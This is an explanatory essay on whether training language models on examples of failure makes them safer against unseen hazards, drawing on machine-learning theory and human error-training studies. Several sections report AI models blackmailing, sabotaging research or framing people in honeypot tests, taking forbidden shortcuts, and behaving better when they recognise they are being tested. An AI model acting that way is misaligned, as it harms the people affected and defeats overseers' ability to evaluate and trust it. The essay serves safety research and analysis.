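# Does Training on Examples of Failure Make AI Systems Safer in Novel Conditions?

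## What training on failure means, and how to tell whether it worked

Training on failure means exposing a learner to errors, accidents or harmful acts in the hope that it will cope better with danger later. Fire services, airlines and software instructors do this with people. Developers of artificial intelligence do versions of it with language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. No developer can list in advance every dangerous situation a model will meet, so the model's response to an unseen hazard, a dangerous situation of a kind absent from its training, matters most.

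People can learn from accounts of failure because they know the accounts are warnings. A pilot who studies a crash report reads the captain's mistakes as things to avoid, even if the report describes them minute by minute. Training a language model on the same report doesn't guarantee that result. Training adjusts the model either towards the text or away from it, and the direction depends on the procedure the developer chose, regardless of the lesson the author intended.

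Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested this with insecure code. Enkhbayar trained one copy of a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on insecure code presented as correct, and another on insecure code under labels such as "DO NOT USE" and "BAD PRACTICE". Each copy was then asked for ordinary functions, such as database queries, that a programmer can write safely or unsafely. Before this training, the model wrote insecure code 16.7% of the time. Afterwards, the copy trained without labels did so 83.3% of the time, and the copy trained with them 76.7%. Every output from the second copy also carried the label, because the model had learned the warning and the insecure code as a single pattern and reproduced both. The percentages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about thirty outputs per condition, so the experiment cannot establish that the labels made no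 difference. But the rise from 16.7% to 76.7% is too large to attribute to chance. Enkhbayar tested no larger models, which may handle such labels differently.

### Six forms of exposure

A failure example is any training item that shows, describes or provokes an error or harmful act. Failure examples can reach a learner in at least six ways, and evidence about one does not apply to another without further argument.

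People can train on failure by making errors themselves. In error management training, an instructor gives learners basic information about, say, new software, sets them difficult tasks, and tells them to expect errors and learn from them. Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, quote a typical instruction: "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" People can also study errors that others made. Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006), in *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance*, gave experienced firefighters case stories in which the officer in command made mistakes with severe consequences. People can also drill an emergency, as a flight crew does when it rehearses an engine failure in a simulator. A drill may contain no human error, since the engine fails and the crew practises the correct response.

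The remaining forms belong to machine learning. A model can imitate labelled failures, as in Enkhbayar's experiment. A developer can penalise failures, for instance by placing the model in a honeypot scenario (a constructed situation that tempts it to misbehave) and lowering its reward whenever it misbehaves. Or the developer can have the model practise recovery, for example by starting an agent at the point where it has already deleted the wrong files and rewarding it for stopping, reporting the damage and restoring what it can. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, which trains models to switch to a safe fallback when they seem unable to succeed. These models change course before the damage, so this is not recovery training in the strict sense, which begins afterwards.

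The same document can be used to study someone else's error or to imitate a labelled failure. A firefighter who reads about a commander's mistake discusses it and judges it. Whether anything comparable happens in a model depends on the training signal.

### How training changes a language model

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, each shifting those probabilities. Developers use three main signals to decide which way to shift them.

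Imitation training makes the text or actions in the training set more probable. Developers use it in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles. They use it again in midtraining, the middle stage, and in much of fine-tuning, the last stage, where the texts are often good answers to users' requests. Imitation training can't directly make a passage less probable. A developer can add a label saying the passage is one to avoid, but the model then learns to predict both the passage and the label. The label might still help indirectly, if the model learned to write bad code only after the label and the label never appeared when people used the model. In Enkhbayar's experiment this failed because the model wrote the label itself.

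Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request and adjusts the model so that the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. A failure example can serve as the worse answer. Unlike a warning label, this makes the training signal treat the two texts differently.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or takes its own actions, these are scored, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more probable. The scorer can be a second model that has learned from human rankings, or a program, such as a test that checks whether code runs correctly. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, that imitation of demonstrations teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and rewards from a checking program teach judgement. Of the three signals, reinforcement learning is closest to how a person learns from mistakes, because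 the failures are the model's own.

Even so, the model learns to avoid a failure only if the scoring makes that failure worse than the alternatives. Arora and colleagues point out that rewarding only success encourages guessing. Suppose a correct action earns one point and everything else earns zero. A guess with a 1% chance of being right then earns 0.01 points on average, while stopping to ask for help earns zero, so training favours the guess even where a wrong one would corrupt a database. If a wrong action instead loses a point, acting scores better on average than asking for help only when the chance of success is above one half. The same failures may therefore train a model to guess or to ask for help when success is unlikely, depending on how they are scored.

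### How far the test lies from the training

Psychologists who study training distinguish analogical from adaptive transfer, and the distinction also applies to models. Analogical transfer means using a learned solution on a problem like those in training, as when someone who has learned to insert a table in one document inserts a table in another. Adaptive transfer means working out a new solution to a problem structured differently from those in training, where repeating the learned procedure is not enough. An example is the same person working out, without help, how to merge a list of addresses into a letter.

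A harder test does not necessarily require adaptive transfer. Keith and Frese, who pooled 24 studies of error management training, counted a test as analogical if it repeated the training tasks under greater time pressure, because the tasks were harder but had the same structure. The same rule is useful for AI. A model trained on honeypot scenarios about blackmail needs only analogical transfer to handle a new blackmail scenario with other names, another company and a tighter deadline. It needs adaptive transfer to notice that a routine clean-up job would switch off a safety monitor, even though that job may look much easier.

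Studies of people usually report results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Keith and Frese found that error management training had an advantage of 0.20 on analogical tests and 0.80 on adaptive ones, which is the main reason to expect failure to prepare a learner for novelty. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.20 puts the average member of the better group ahead of about 58% of the other group, and a d of 0.80 puts that person ahead of about 79%. Experiments on models mostly report how often a model misbehaves, as a percentage, and a fall of ten percentage points has no fixed equivalent in d.

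### Three possible results

Training on failure can make a learner safer on unseen hazards, change its behaviour only in the trained cases, or teach it the hazardous behaviour, as it did in Enkhbayar's experiment.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, reports both of the milder results in one set of experiments. The team tested Claude Sonnet 4 in honeypot scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of runs. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, in which the assistant always behaved well, reduced the rate only to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these to about 1%. But training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated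 audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this worse than no benefit, because the honeypots no longer revealed a problem that was still there.

The same team then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which is never tempted itself, gives advice. A set of these about 1/28 the size of the largest honeypot set produced the same improvement on the honeypots, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the audit. Advocates of failure training hope for this kind of result, but it does not clearly support their method. The conversations count as failure examples because they describe ways of breaking rules, but the assistant in them always behaves well. The gain may come mostly from the assistant's good reasoning rather than from the misconduct discussed.

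Harm from training can also spread. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have, warns that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model's understanding of itself. A model could therefore get better at handling the hazards it trained on but worse elsewhere, and a single score would not show this.

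### What a fair test needs

Extra training of almost any kind changes a learner, so a group trained on failures should be compared with a group given an equal amount of training on successes alone. Joung and colleagues came close to this design with 59 firefighters. Both groups worked through the same incidents, and their stories differed only in whether the commander made errors and whether consequences followed. The study found "some support" for learning from errors. Enkhbayar's results show why the comparison group is needed. A copy of the model trained only on carefully secure code produced insecure outputs 10.0% of the time, against 16.7% for the untrained model. There were so few outputs that the drop could be chance. But if a model trained on failures had also reached 10%, anyone comparing it only with the untrained model would have credited the failures with a gain that secure code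 alone might produce. Dataset size can also affect the results, so Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts, and the results held.

An untrained group is still worth including alongside the success-only group. None of the 24 studies Keith and Frese analysed had one, so their effect sizes compare error management training with other training and don't show how much either helped. Keith and Frese also insist on testing after training has finished, citing a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan in which people learned three movements. Those who practised one movement at a time did better during practice than those who practised in random order, but worse on the later test.

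To test whether the training works in novel conditions, developers have to exclude whole kinds of hazard from it. If a developer generates 10,000 blackmail scenarios and sets aside 500 for the test, the test measures only analogical transfer. A hazard excluded from fine-tuning may still appear in the web pages used for pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues addressed this by using models pretrained before the test scenarios were published.

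Tests of safety should also measure usefulness. A model that refuses every programming request writes no insecure code, so a test that counted only insecure code would give it a perfect score. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". Arora and colleagues accordingly check both that the model falls back when acting would be unreliable and that it still solves the tasks it could solve before.

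The last requirement, a check that the learner has not merely recognised the test, is the hardest to meet. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a line to a honeypot task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own finding about the related Claude Mythos 5.2 that, in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity tied recognition of a test to a choice it made, but objects that Anthropic did not report the effect's direction or size.

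Models do not always behave better in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its score, and telling it a false purpose lowered it. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* that 24 of 37 open models could tell test conversations from real ones better than chance. Across 35 models, compliance with harmful requests averaged 18.0% for the plain request, 13.2% when the models were told about a grader and 12.2% when they were told firmly that the situation was real. A developer therefore cannot correct for a model's recognition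 of tests by subtracting a fixed amount, and has to test the same hazard under several descriptions or compare the test with real use.

Both groups in the comparison need this check, because a model trained on thousands of staged hazards may have become better at recognizing when a hazard is staged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on the synthetic honeypots. Anthropic withheld the full results of Haiku 4.5's blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model's output, like Sonnet 4.5's, often mentioned being in a test (Haiku 4.5 system card, quoted in Willison, 2025). Other models also detect tests, so the honeypot training may not be the cause, but the scenarios could no longer show whether that training had worked.

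## What learning theory predicts

Some effects of failure examples follow from the training procedure alone and can be shown with simple arithmetic. The arithmetic describes simplified learners, so its predictions still need to be tested in experiments.

### What examples of success leave open

The oldest formal case for showing a learner some failures comes from the study of grammar. In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked what a learner can work out about a language from correct sentences alone. Gold modeled a language as a set of strings. The learner sees these strings one at a time, with every string appearing eventually, and after each one guesses which language in a known collection it is seeing. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is always right. Gold proved that no learner can always succeed when the collection contains every finite language and at least one infinite one, as *Unsupervised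 Language Acquisition* explains.

The argument uses an opponent who chooses the order of the strings. The opponent repeats the strings of a small finite language until the learner settles on it, as a successful learner must. Then the opponent adds one new string from the infinite language, waits for the learner to settle on the larger set, and continues this way forever. Every string of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner never stops changing its guess. A learner that guesses the infinite language from the start fails if the true language is finite, because no correct string will ever contradict its guess. Negative examples solve this. As *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes, the learner can keep guessing the infinite language until it sees a string marked as wrong, after which only the finite languages remain.

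The same reasoning applies to conduct if the strings are actions and the language is the set of acceptable actions. A rule that permits too much fits every example of good conduct, so only an example of failure can contradict it. This is an argument for training on failures, but it has two limits. First, Gold's learner receives examples labeled as negative, whereas a language model that imitates text may not treat negative examples differently from positive ones. Second, each failure rules out only the rules that would have permitted it, so a learner can train on many failures and still end up with a rule that permits unsafe actions that were not among them.

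The argument also weakens if the learner has an easier task. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) required the learner only to produce new correct strings, not to identify the language. They proved that correct examples are enough for every countable collection of languages, meaning any collection whose members can be numbered. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes this goal as closer to what language models do. A model that can choose among many acceptable actions may therefore need no examples of failure. But an agent can't choose which hazards it meets the way this learner chooses which string to produce. If it has to judge whether a particular odd command is permitted, it again faces something like Gold's problem.

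### Imitation and the warning label

Imitation training minimises the next-token loss. For a text of $n$ tokens this is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to token $y_t$ after the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum and a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, so training lowers the loss by making each token of the text more probable in its place.

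A language model assigns each candidate token a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, works out what one training step does in a simplified network. The logit of the token in the training text rises in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability, and the logit of every other token falls in proportion to that token's own probability. The calculation is the same whether the text shows good or bad conduct.

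To calculate how much a warning label can help, split the probability that the model behaves badly into two parts:

$$P(\text{bad}) = P(\text{bad}\mid\text{warning})\,P(\text{warning}) + P(\text{bad}\mid\text{no warning})\,P(\text{no warning}).$$

Suppose that after training the model writes bad code 95% of the time when it has just written a warning and 10% of the time otherwise. If it writes warnings in 1% of its answers, then $P(\text{bad}) = 0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.10 \times 0.99$, or about 0.11. If it writes them in 80% of its answers, $P(\text{bad}) = 0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.78$. The model has learned the same link between warnings and bad code in both cases. The overall rate of bad code depends on how often it writes the warning, which depends on how often warnings followed similar requests in training. Enkhbayar's model is the extreme case because it labelled every output.

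Training a model to write bad code after a warning may also raise the 10% rate of bad code without one, because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. If that rate rose to 20%, a model that almost never wrote warnings would still behave badly about 21% of the time. The formula doesn't give the size of this increase, which only experiments can measure.

The position of the warning matters too. A model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so a warning at the end of a passage can't affect how the model learns to predict the passage. An accident report that narrates the captain's errors and condemns them on the last page trains the model to produce the errors with no warning before them. A developer can avoid this by putting the judgement first or by leaving the failure out of the loss. With the second method, the failure stays in the context but the model learns to predict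 only what follows it, such as a correction, so the training step does not directly make the failure more likely.

### Preference training fixes only a difference

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a widely used form of preference training that needs no separate scoring model. It was the work of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For a request with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, the loss is

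$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Rafailov and colleagues start from a standard model of human choice in which the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Anything that changes both rewards equally therefore cancels out. Training gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

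Because the loss depends only on the difference, it can improve even as the good answer becomes less likely. Suppose that during training the good answer's log-probability falls from −2 to −3 and the bad answer's from −3 to −6, so the gap grows from 1 to 3. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and the frozen copy at the starting values, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60. But the good answer's probability has dropped from 13.5% to 5.0% and the bad answer's from 5.0% to 0.2%, while the combined probability of all other answers has risen from 81% to about 95%. The loss does not depend on what those other answers are.

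Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the good answer's probability. It is harmless when the probability moves to answers with the same meaning, such as from "Yes" to "yes", but dangerous when it moves to answers with the opposite meaning. In their simplest demonstration, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

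A toy version of the theory shows how this can happen. A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of its internal state, which is a list of numbers, and a second list specific to that token. In the toy version, each list has only one number, and the tokens' numbers are −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". To raise the logit of "No" relative to that of "Never", training moves the state in the direction of their difference, which is −2 − (−3) = +1. Moving the state by one unit changes the logit of "Never" by −3 and that of "No" by −2, so the gap widens, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 2. This happens because "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, and subtracting one from the other removes most of it, leaving a difference that points towards "Yes".

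Razin and colleagues conclude that displacement is worst when the model represents the two answers similarly. They propose a similarity score for finding such pairs, so that a developer can remove them before training. A safe transcript and an unsafe one that differ in a single step make an excellent lesson for a human trainee, because the contrast isolates the mistake, but their similarity makes these near misses risky for DPO. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the good answer counteracts displacement, because that term improves only when the good answer becomes more probable.

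The problem also extends to test data, where *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of good and bad answers both fell. However, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that lowering the probability of worse answers may help explain why DPO often generalises better than imitation.

### Where a penalty sends the probability

Reinforcement learning minimises $-\mathbb{E}[r]$, the negative of the average reward $r$. In the simplest scheme, a success scores +1 and a failure −1. Because probabilities sum to one, a penalty that makes a failure less likely must raise the total probability of the other outputs.

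*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) gives a formula for how one penalty step changes the logits. If the model chose action $a$, with current probability $p_a$, the penalty lowers that action's logit by $\beta(1-p_a)$ and raises the logit of every other action $v$ by $\beta p_v$, where $\beta$ now stands for the strength of the step. This is the imitation step with its sign reversed. The logit of the most likely alternative rises the most.

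The table shows the formula applied to an agent that has run out of disk space and has four options. Here $\beta = 1$, which is a large step, and each action is treated as a single token.

| Action | Before training | After a penalty for deleting | After a further penalty for overwriting | After one reward for asking instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's files | 40.0% | 20.2% | 28.5% | 31.6% |
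| Overwrite the user's files | 45.0% | 64.8% | 52.7% | 33.8% |
| Ask the user | 10.0% | 10.2% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| Stop and report | 5.0% | 4.8% | 5.9% | 5.6% |

The penalty halves the rate of deletion, but almost all of the probability removed from deletion goes to overwriting, which is just as harmful, so the agent is no safer. Even with a very small step, overwriting would gain 93% of the probability that deletion loses. A further penalty for overwriting moves some of the probability back to deletion and raises the combined probability of the two safe options only from 15% to 19%. A single reward of the same strength for asking raises that combined probability far more, though the agent has to try asking before the scorer can reward it.

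If two of the starting values are swapped, so that asking has 45% and overwriting 10%, the same penalty for deletion raises asking to about 65%. The failure example and the penalty are identical in both cases, so the difference in outcome depends entirely on the probabilities the model already gave to the alternatives. *ExPO* (2025) makes the general point that penalties alone are ineffective unless the model already gives correct outputs a high probability.

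Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the same pattern for a slightly different loss and are more optimistic about it. They argue that a penalty refines the model's existing knowledge by moving probability to alternatives that were already fairly likely. Once the model stops making a mistake, the updates from that mistake stop, which protects the rest of its knowledge. When they trained models on mathematics problems using only the models' wrong answers, accuracy rose. This is good evidence that the method works in mathematics, where a capable model's second most likely answer is often right. A safety failure may come from a strong tendency towards some goal, in which case the second most likely response may be another way to pursue the same goal.

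Ren calls the shift towards the strongest alternative the squeezing effect, and finds it most severe when the penalised output was already improbable. If a model gives four actions probabilities of 60%, 25%, 14% and 1%, penalising the last with $\beta = 1$ raises the first to 69% and lowers the middle two to 20% and 10%. The model rarely produced the failure anyway, so the penalty mostly reinforces the action it already favoured. This matters for failures that a developer writes by hand or copies from another model, because the model being trained may rarely produce them. The loss that Zhu and colleagues analyse has a weaker effect on improbable outputs, because it scales each update by the probability of the penalised token. They also use only failures that the model itself produced. These differences may explain why their models kept a wide range of answers, whereas Ren expects repeated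 penalties to narrow the range.

Pairing each penalty with a reward for a good answer reduces the squeezing but doesn't eliminate it. In Ren's simplified network, the squeezing cancels out when both answers start from the same context. But two real answers share a context only until they diverge, after which the reward and the penalty apply to different situations and the squeezing can build up again. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* proposes weakening penalties where the model was uncertain, so that it keeps its unusual alternatives, and strengthening them where it was confidently wrong.

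### Recovering from one's own mistakes

Mistakes can also compound when an agent works through a long task, because each action affects what it sees next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse a learner that imitates an expert for $T$ steps. Suppose that in the situations the expert visits, the learner picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. The expert seldom gets into trouble, so its demonstrations show little about how to recover. After its first mistake, the learner may be in a situation it has never seen, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong.

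A first mistake at step $t$ can then cost up to $T-t+1$ steps, counting the mistake itself. Adding this up over all the steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

which grows with $\epsilon T^2$. At one mistake per thousand steps, the bound is about 5 bad steps in a task of 100 steps and about 20 in a task of 200. Doubling the length quadruples the damage. Ross and colleagues state the bound as $T^2\epsilon$ above the expert's own cost, and note that some problems really do show this quadratic growth. Language models are exposed to the same problem, since each new token depends on tokens that the model wrote earlier.

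Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It first trains the learner on recordings of the expert. The learner then acts on its own and makes mistakes, and the expert supplies the right action for every situation the learner reached. DAgger adds these corrections to the data, retrains the learner on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. The learner therefore trains on situations its mistakes led to, but imitates only the expert's actions.

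If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, and one error adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, then the learner's extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uT\epsilon$ on average. The proof starts with the expert doing the whole task, then gives the learner the first step, the first two steps, and so on. Each change replaces one expert action with one learner action, which adds at most $u\epsilon$ to the average cost. After $T$ changes, the learner does the whole task and the added costs sum to at most $uT\epsilon$.

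The improvement depends on $u$, which measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. With $u = 3$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the bound is 0.3. If a mistake ruins the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound returns to $\epsilon T^2$, or 10 in this example. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement can vanish in this case. An agent that has edited the wrong file can restore it, so practice at restoring files is useful. If it has sent a confidential document to a stranger, even a perfect expert can do little, so training has to prevent the mistake.

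The better bound also requires a small $\epsilon$ on the learner's own situations, which may be harder to achieve because they are messier than the expert's. Someone must also know the right action in each of those situations. DAgger covers the situations that the learner reached during training, so it doesn't cover an unseen hazard unless the hazard resembles one of them.

### Training against the worst case

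Adversarial training searches for failures instead of waiting for them. In its standard form it is a contest between two sides:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{w \in W}\;L(\phi, w).$$

An adversary picks from a set $W$ the disturbance $w$ that maximizes the loss $L$, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters $\phi$ to minimize that worst-case loss. For a chatbot, $W$ might be all the prompts a particular search program can generate.

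*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train a controller for a simulated drone. The adversary is a small neural network that pushes the drone with a force of up to 20% of its weight. Training alternates between four updates of the controller and four of the adversary.

If the worst loss over $W$ is below some limit, then the loss is below that limit for every disturbance in $W$, including those that never came up in training. This guarantee does not extend to a push of 30% of the drone's weight, or to a broken rotor, which is not a push. Even inside $W$, the guarantee is uncertain in practice. A neural network that searches for the worst disturbance may miss it, in which case the largest loss it finds underestimates the true maximum. A better adversary might then find a disturbance in $W$ for which the controller's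 loss exceeds the limit.

### New tasks, familiar hazards

AI agents often manage tasks that were absent from training but fail to do them safely. Slutzky and colleagues also ask the broader question of whether training methods cause this failure or safe behaviour is inherently harder to generalise.

The theorem concerns a simple controlled system whose state $x_t$ changes according to $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Dw_t$, where $u_t$ is the agent's action, $w_t$ is a disturbance, and the matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$ describe the system. A matrix $Q$ defines the task by setting the penalty for each kind of deviation, and a fixed matrix $R$ sets the penalties for actions. For each task, $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$ is the best controller when worst-case disturbances are ignored, and $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$ is the best controller under the worst-case disturbance.

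The theorem compares how sharply the two controllers change from task to task. The Lipschitz constant of a mapping, written Lip, is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. If it is high, two nearly identical tasks may need very different controllers, and a learner that has mastered one can't assume much about the other. Slutzky and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\;\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}),$$

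where the double bars measure the size of a matrix and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the extremes of $A$, $B$ and $R$ line up.

The proof assumes that the system settles down quickly when left alone, that the matrices are compatible enough for the problem to split into separate one-dimensional problems, and that a mild condition holds on the direction in which the extremes line up. Even then, the factor in front can be less than one, in which case the theorem does not show that safety is harder. With $\|B\| = 0.5$, $\|R^{-1}\| = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, values from the paper's simulations, the factor is 4.9 at $\|A\| = 0.05$ but 0.7 at $\|A\| = 0.35$. In the simulations, the safe controller's estimated constant was consistently the larger one, even where the assumptions failed. The theorem therefore proves that safety can be much harder to generalise, but the evidence that it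 usually is comes from experiments.

The experiment closest to current AI agents used office software for keeping customer records. A large model, GPT-5.2, demonstrated 30 kinds of task, such as creating an account or updating a contact. One version of the model followed seven safety rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number with the wrong number of digits, while the other only did the tasks. A small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, learned to imitate one version or the other on 24 of the tasks, without seeing the rules in writing, and was tested on the remaining 6.

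On new examples of the 24 familiar tasks, the student differed from the safe teacher in 16.5% of actions and from the unsafe teacher in 15.8%, averaged over eight runs. On the 6 new tasks, these rates rose to 25.9% and 16.9%. The student's ability to do the work carried over almost completely to the new tasks, but the safe way of doing it did not. The simulated drone showed a larger gap of the same kind when it flew to new targets.

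These percentages count every action that doesn't exactly match the teacher's, whether or not it is unsafe, so a sensible warning in different words counts as an error. Only the safe teacher writes many warnings. About one in eight of its actions is an extra step that the unsafe teacher doesn't take, which is enough to account for the whole nine-point gap. Some of the gap may therefore reflect wording. But the student matched the safe teacher well on familiar tasks, where the wording also had to match, so something about the new tasks made the safe teacher harder to imitate.

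The hazards in the test, invalid phone numbers and missing contact details, had also appeared in the student's training, and only the tasks around them were new. An unseen hazard should be harder still. On the other hand, the student was very small, learned only by imitation, and had no access to the reasons behind the rules. Slutzky and colleagues say their results do not cover methods in which an agent learns by acting for itself.

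### Predictions for the evidence

If these arguments carry over from simplified learners to real ones, experiments should show the following.

- Models that imitate labelled failures should behave badly in proportion to how often they produce the label, or something like it, in ordinary use. Labels placed before the failure should protect better than labels placed after it. Bad behaviour that appears without any label would reveal the leak that the calculation leaves open.
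- Preference training on near-identical pairs should sometimes make the good answer rarer even as the loss improves. Developers who track only the gap between the answers will miss this, and adding imitation of the good answers should reduce it.
- Penalties should work well where the model's next most likely action is safe, and should replace one failure with another where it isn't. When safe actions are rare to begin with, penalties combined with examples of good conduct should beat penalties alone.
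- Recovery training should help most in long tasks with reversible mistakes, especially if practice starts from situations the learner actually gets into. It should do little for mistakes that are final. The argument behind DAgger counts only errors and their costs, so it should apply to a pilot in a simulator as well as to a model.
- Adversarial training should protect against new disturbances from the set that the adversary searched, and protection should become unreliable outside it.
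- Safe behaviour should carry over to new tasks less well than competence does. If nearby tasks can need quite different safe actions, a wider range of training tasks should help more than extra examples of the same ones.

These calculations all treat a failure as an output to make more or less likely, or as a situation to respond to. None includes the reason the act was wrong. If a model trained on failures with explanations handles unseen hazards better than one trained on the same failures without them, it has learned something from the explanations that these calculations leave out.

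## Experiments that let people make errors while learning

Since the late 1980s, psychologists have tested whether asking why they made an error prepares people for new problems, mostly in experiments on error management training.

### What happens in a session

Keith and Frese, in *Self-Regulation in Error Management Training* (2005), taught 55 university students to make slides in PowerPoint, one student at a time. Each student read a two-page manual and made a simple practice slide by following written steps. During the 30-minute training, they copied two printed slides as closely as possible. Students in the error-avoidance group had written steps for every action. The others had no instructions for the solution. A poster gave them messages such as "There is always a way to leave the error situation!", and the experimenter repeated these aloud. She stepped in only when a student could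 not continue, for instance after losing a toolbar.

The test took another 36 minutes, and students worked without the manual. They copied three harder slides, knowing that they now had to show what they had learned. Raters divided the work into 64 subtasks and sorted them by how much they differed from the training. Inserting a table with four rows and columns counted as analogical transfer, because students had practiced on one with three. Making a bar chart, which no training slide contained, counted as adaptive transfer. The adaptive subtasks thus tested unfamiliar functions of the same program on the same day as the training.

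Trainers deliberately choose tasks so hard that learners are certain to make errors. *Integrating Errors into the Training Process* (Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues, 2003) describes an early experiment that included tasks nobody had been able to complete in pilot tests. One was to type "øre", the name of a Danish coin, in a 1980s word processor.

Most studies compare error management training with step-by-step training, in which the trainer often corrects errors immediately. People trained step by step don't explore and aren't told that errors are welcome, so if they do worse, either difference could be the reason. Other studies isolate the effect of telling people that errors are welcome by using a comparison group that explores the same tasks without being told this.

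### The pooled results

In their 2008 meta-analysis, Keith and Frese combined 24 studies with 2,183 people. A positive d in the table favours error management training.

| Studies included | Number of studies | People | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 2,183 | 0.44 |
| Performance measured during training | 4 | 505 | −0.15 |
| Performance measured after training | 20 | 1,678 | 0.56 |
| Analogical transfer | 13 | 1,647 | 0.20 |
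| Adaptive transfer | 11 | 536 | 0.80 |
| Tasks with clear feedback | 17 | 1,178 | 0.56 |
| Tasks with unclear feedback | 7 | 1,005 | 0.19 |
| Compared with step-by-step training | 16 | 1,257 | 0.58 |
| Compared with exploring without encouragement | 13 | 1,158 | 0.19 |

Making errors does not improve people's performance during training itself. The effect of −0.15 is small enough that it could be chance, but Keith's dissertation, *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, reports a clearer difference. Among 110 students learning a computer program, the error-avoidance group did better during training but worse on novel tasks afterwards, so judging the two methods by performance during training would have been misleading.

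The advantage of 0.80 on adaptive tests is large. Heimbeck and colleagues found an effect of similar size in the first test of their spreadsheet course, where students who had error management training completed an average of 8.7 steps of medium difficulty and students who had step-by-step training completed 5.6 (d = 0.90).

Clear feedback should matter, because nobody can learn from an error without noticing it. Someone who inserts a table in a document sees at once whether it worked, while a beginner using a statistics program may get pages of output without realizing that the results are wrong. The averages fit this, at 0.56 for clear feedback and 0.19 for unclear feedback, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keith and Frese point out that clear feedback may help people in the comparison groups just as much.

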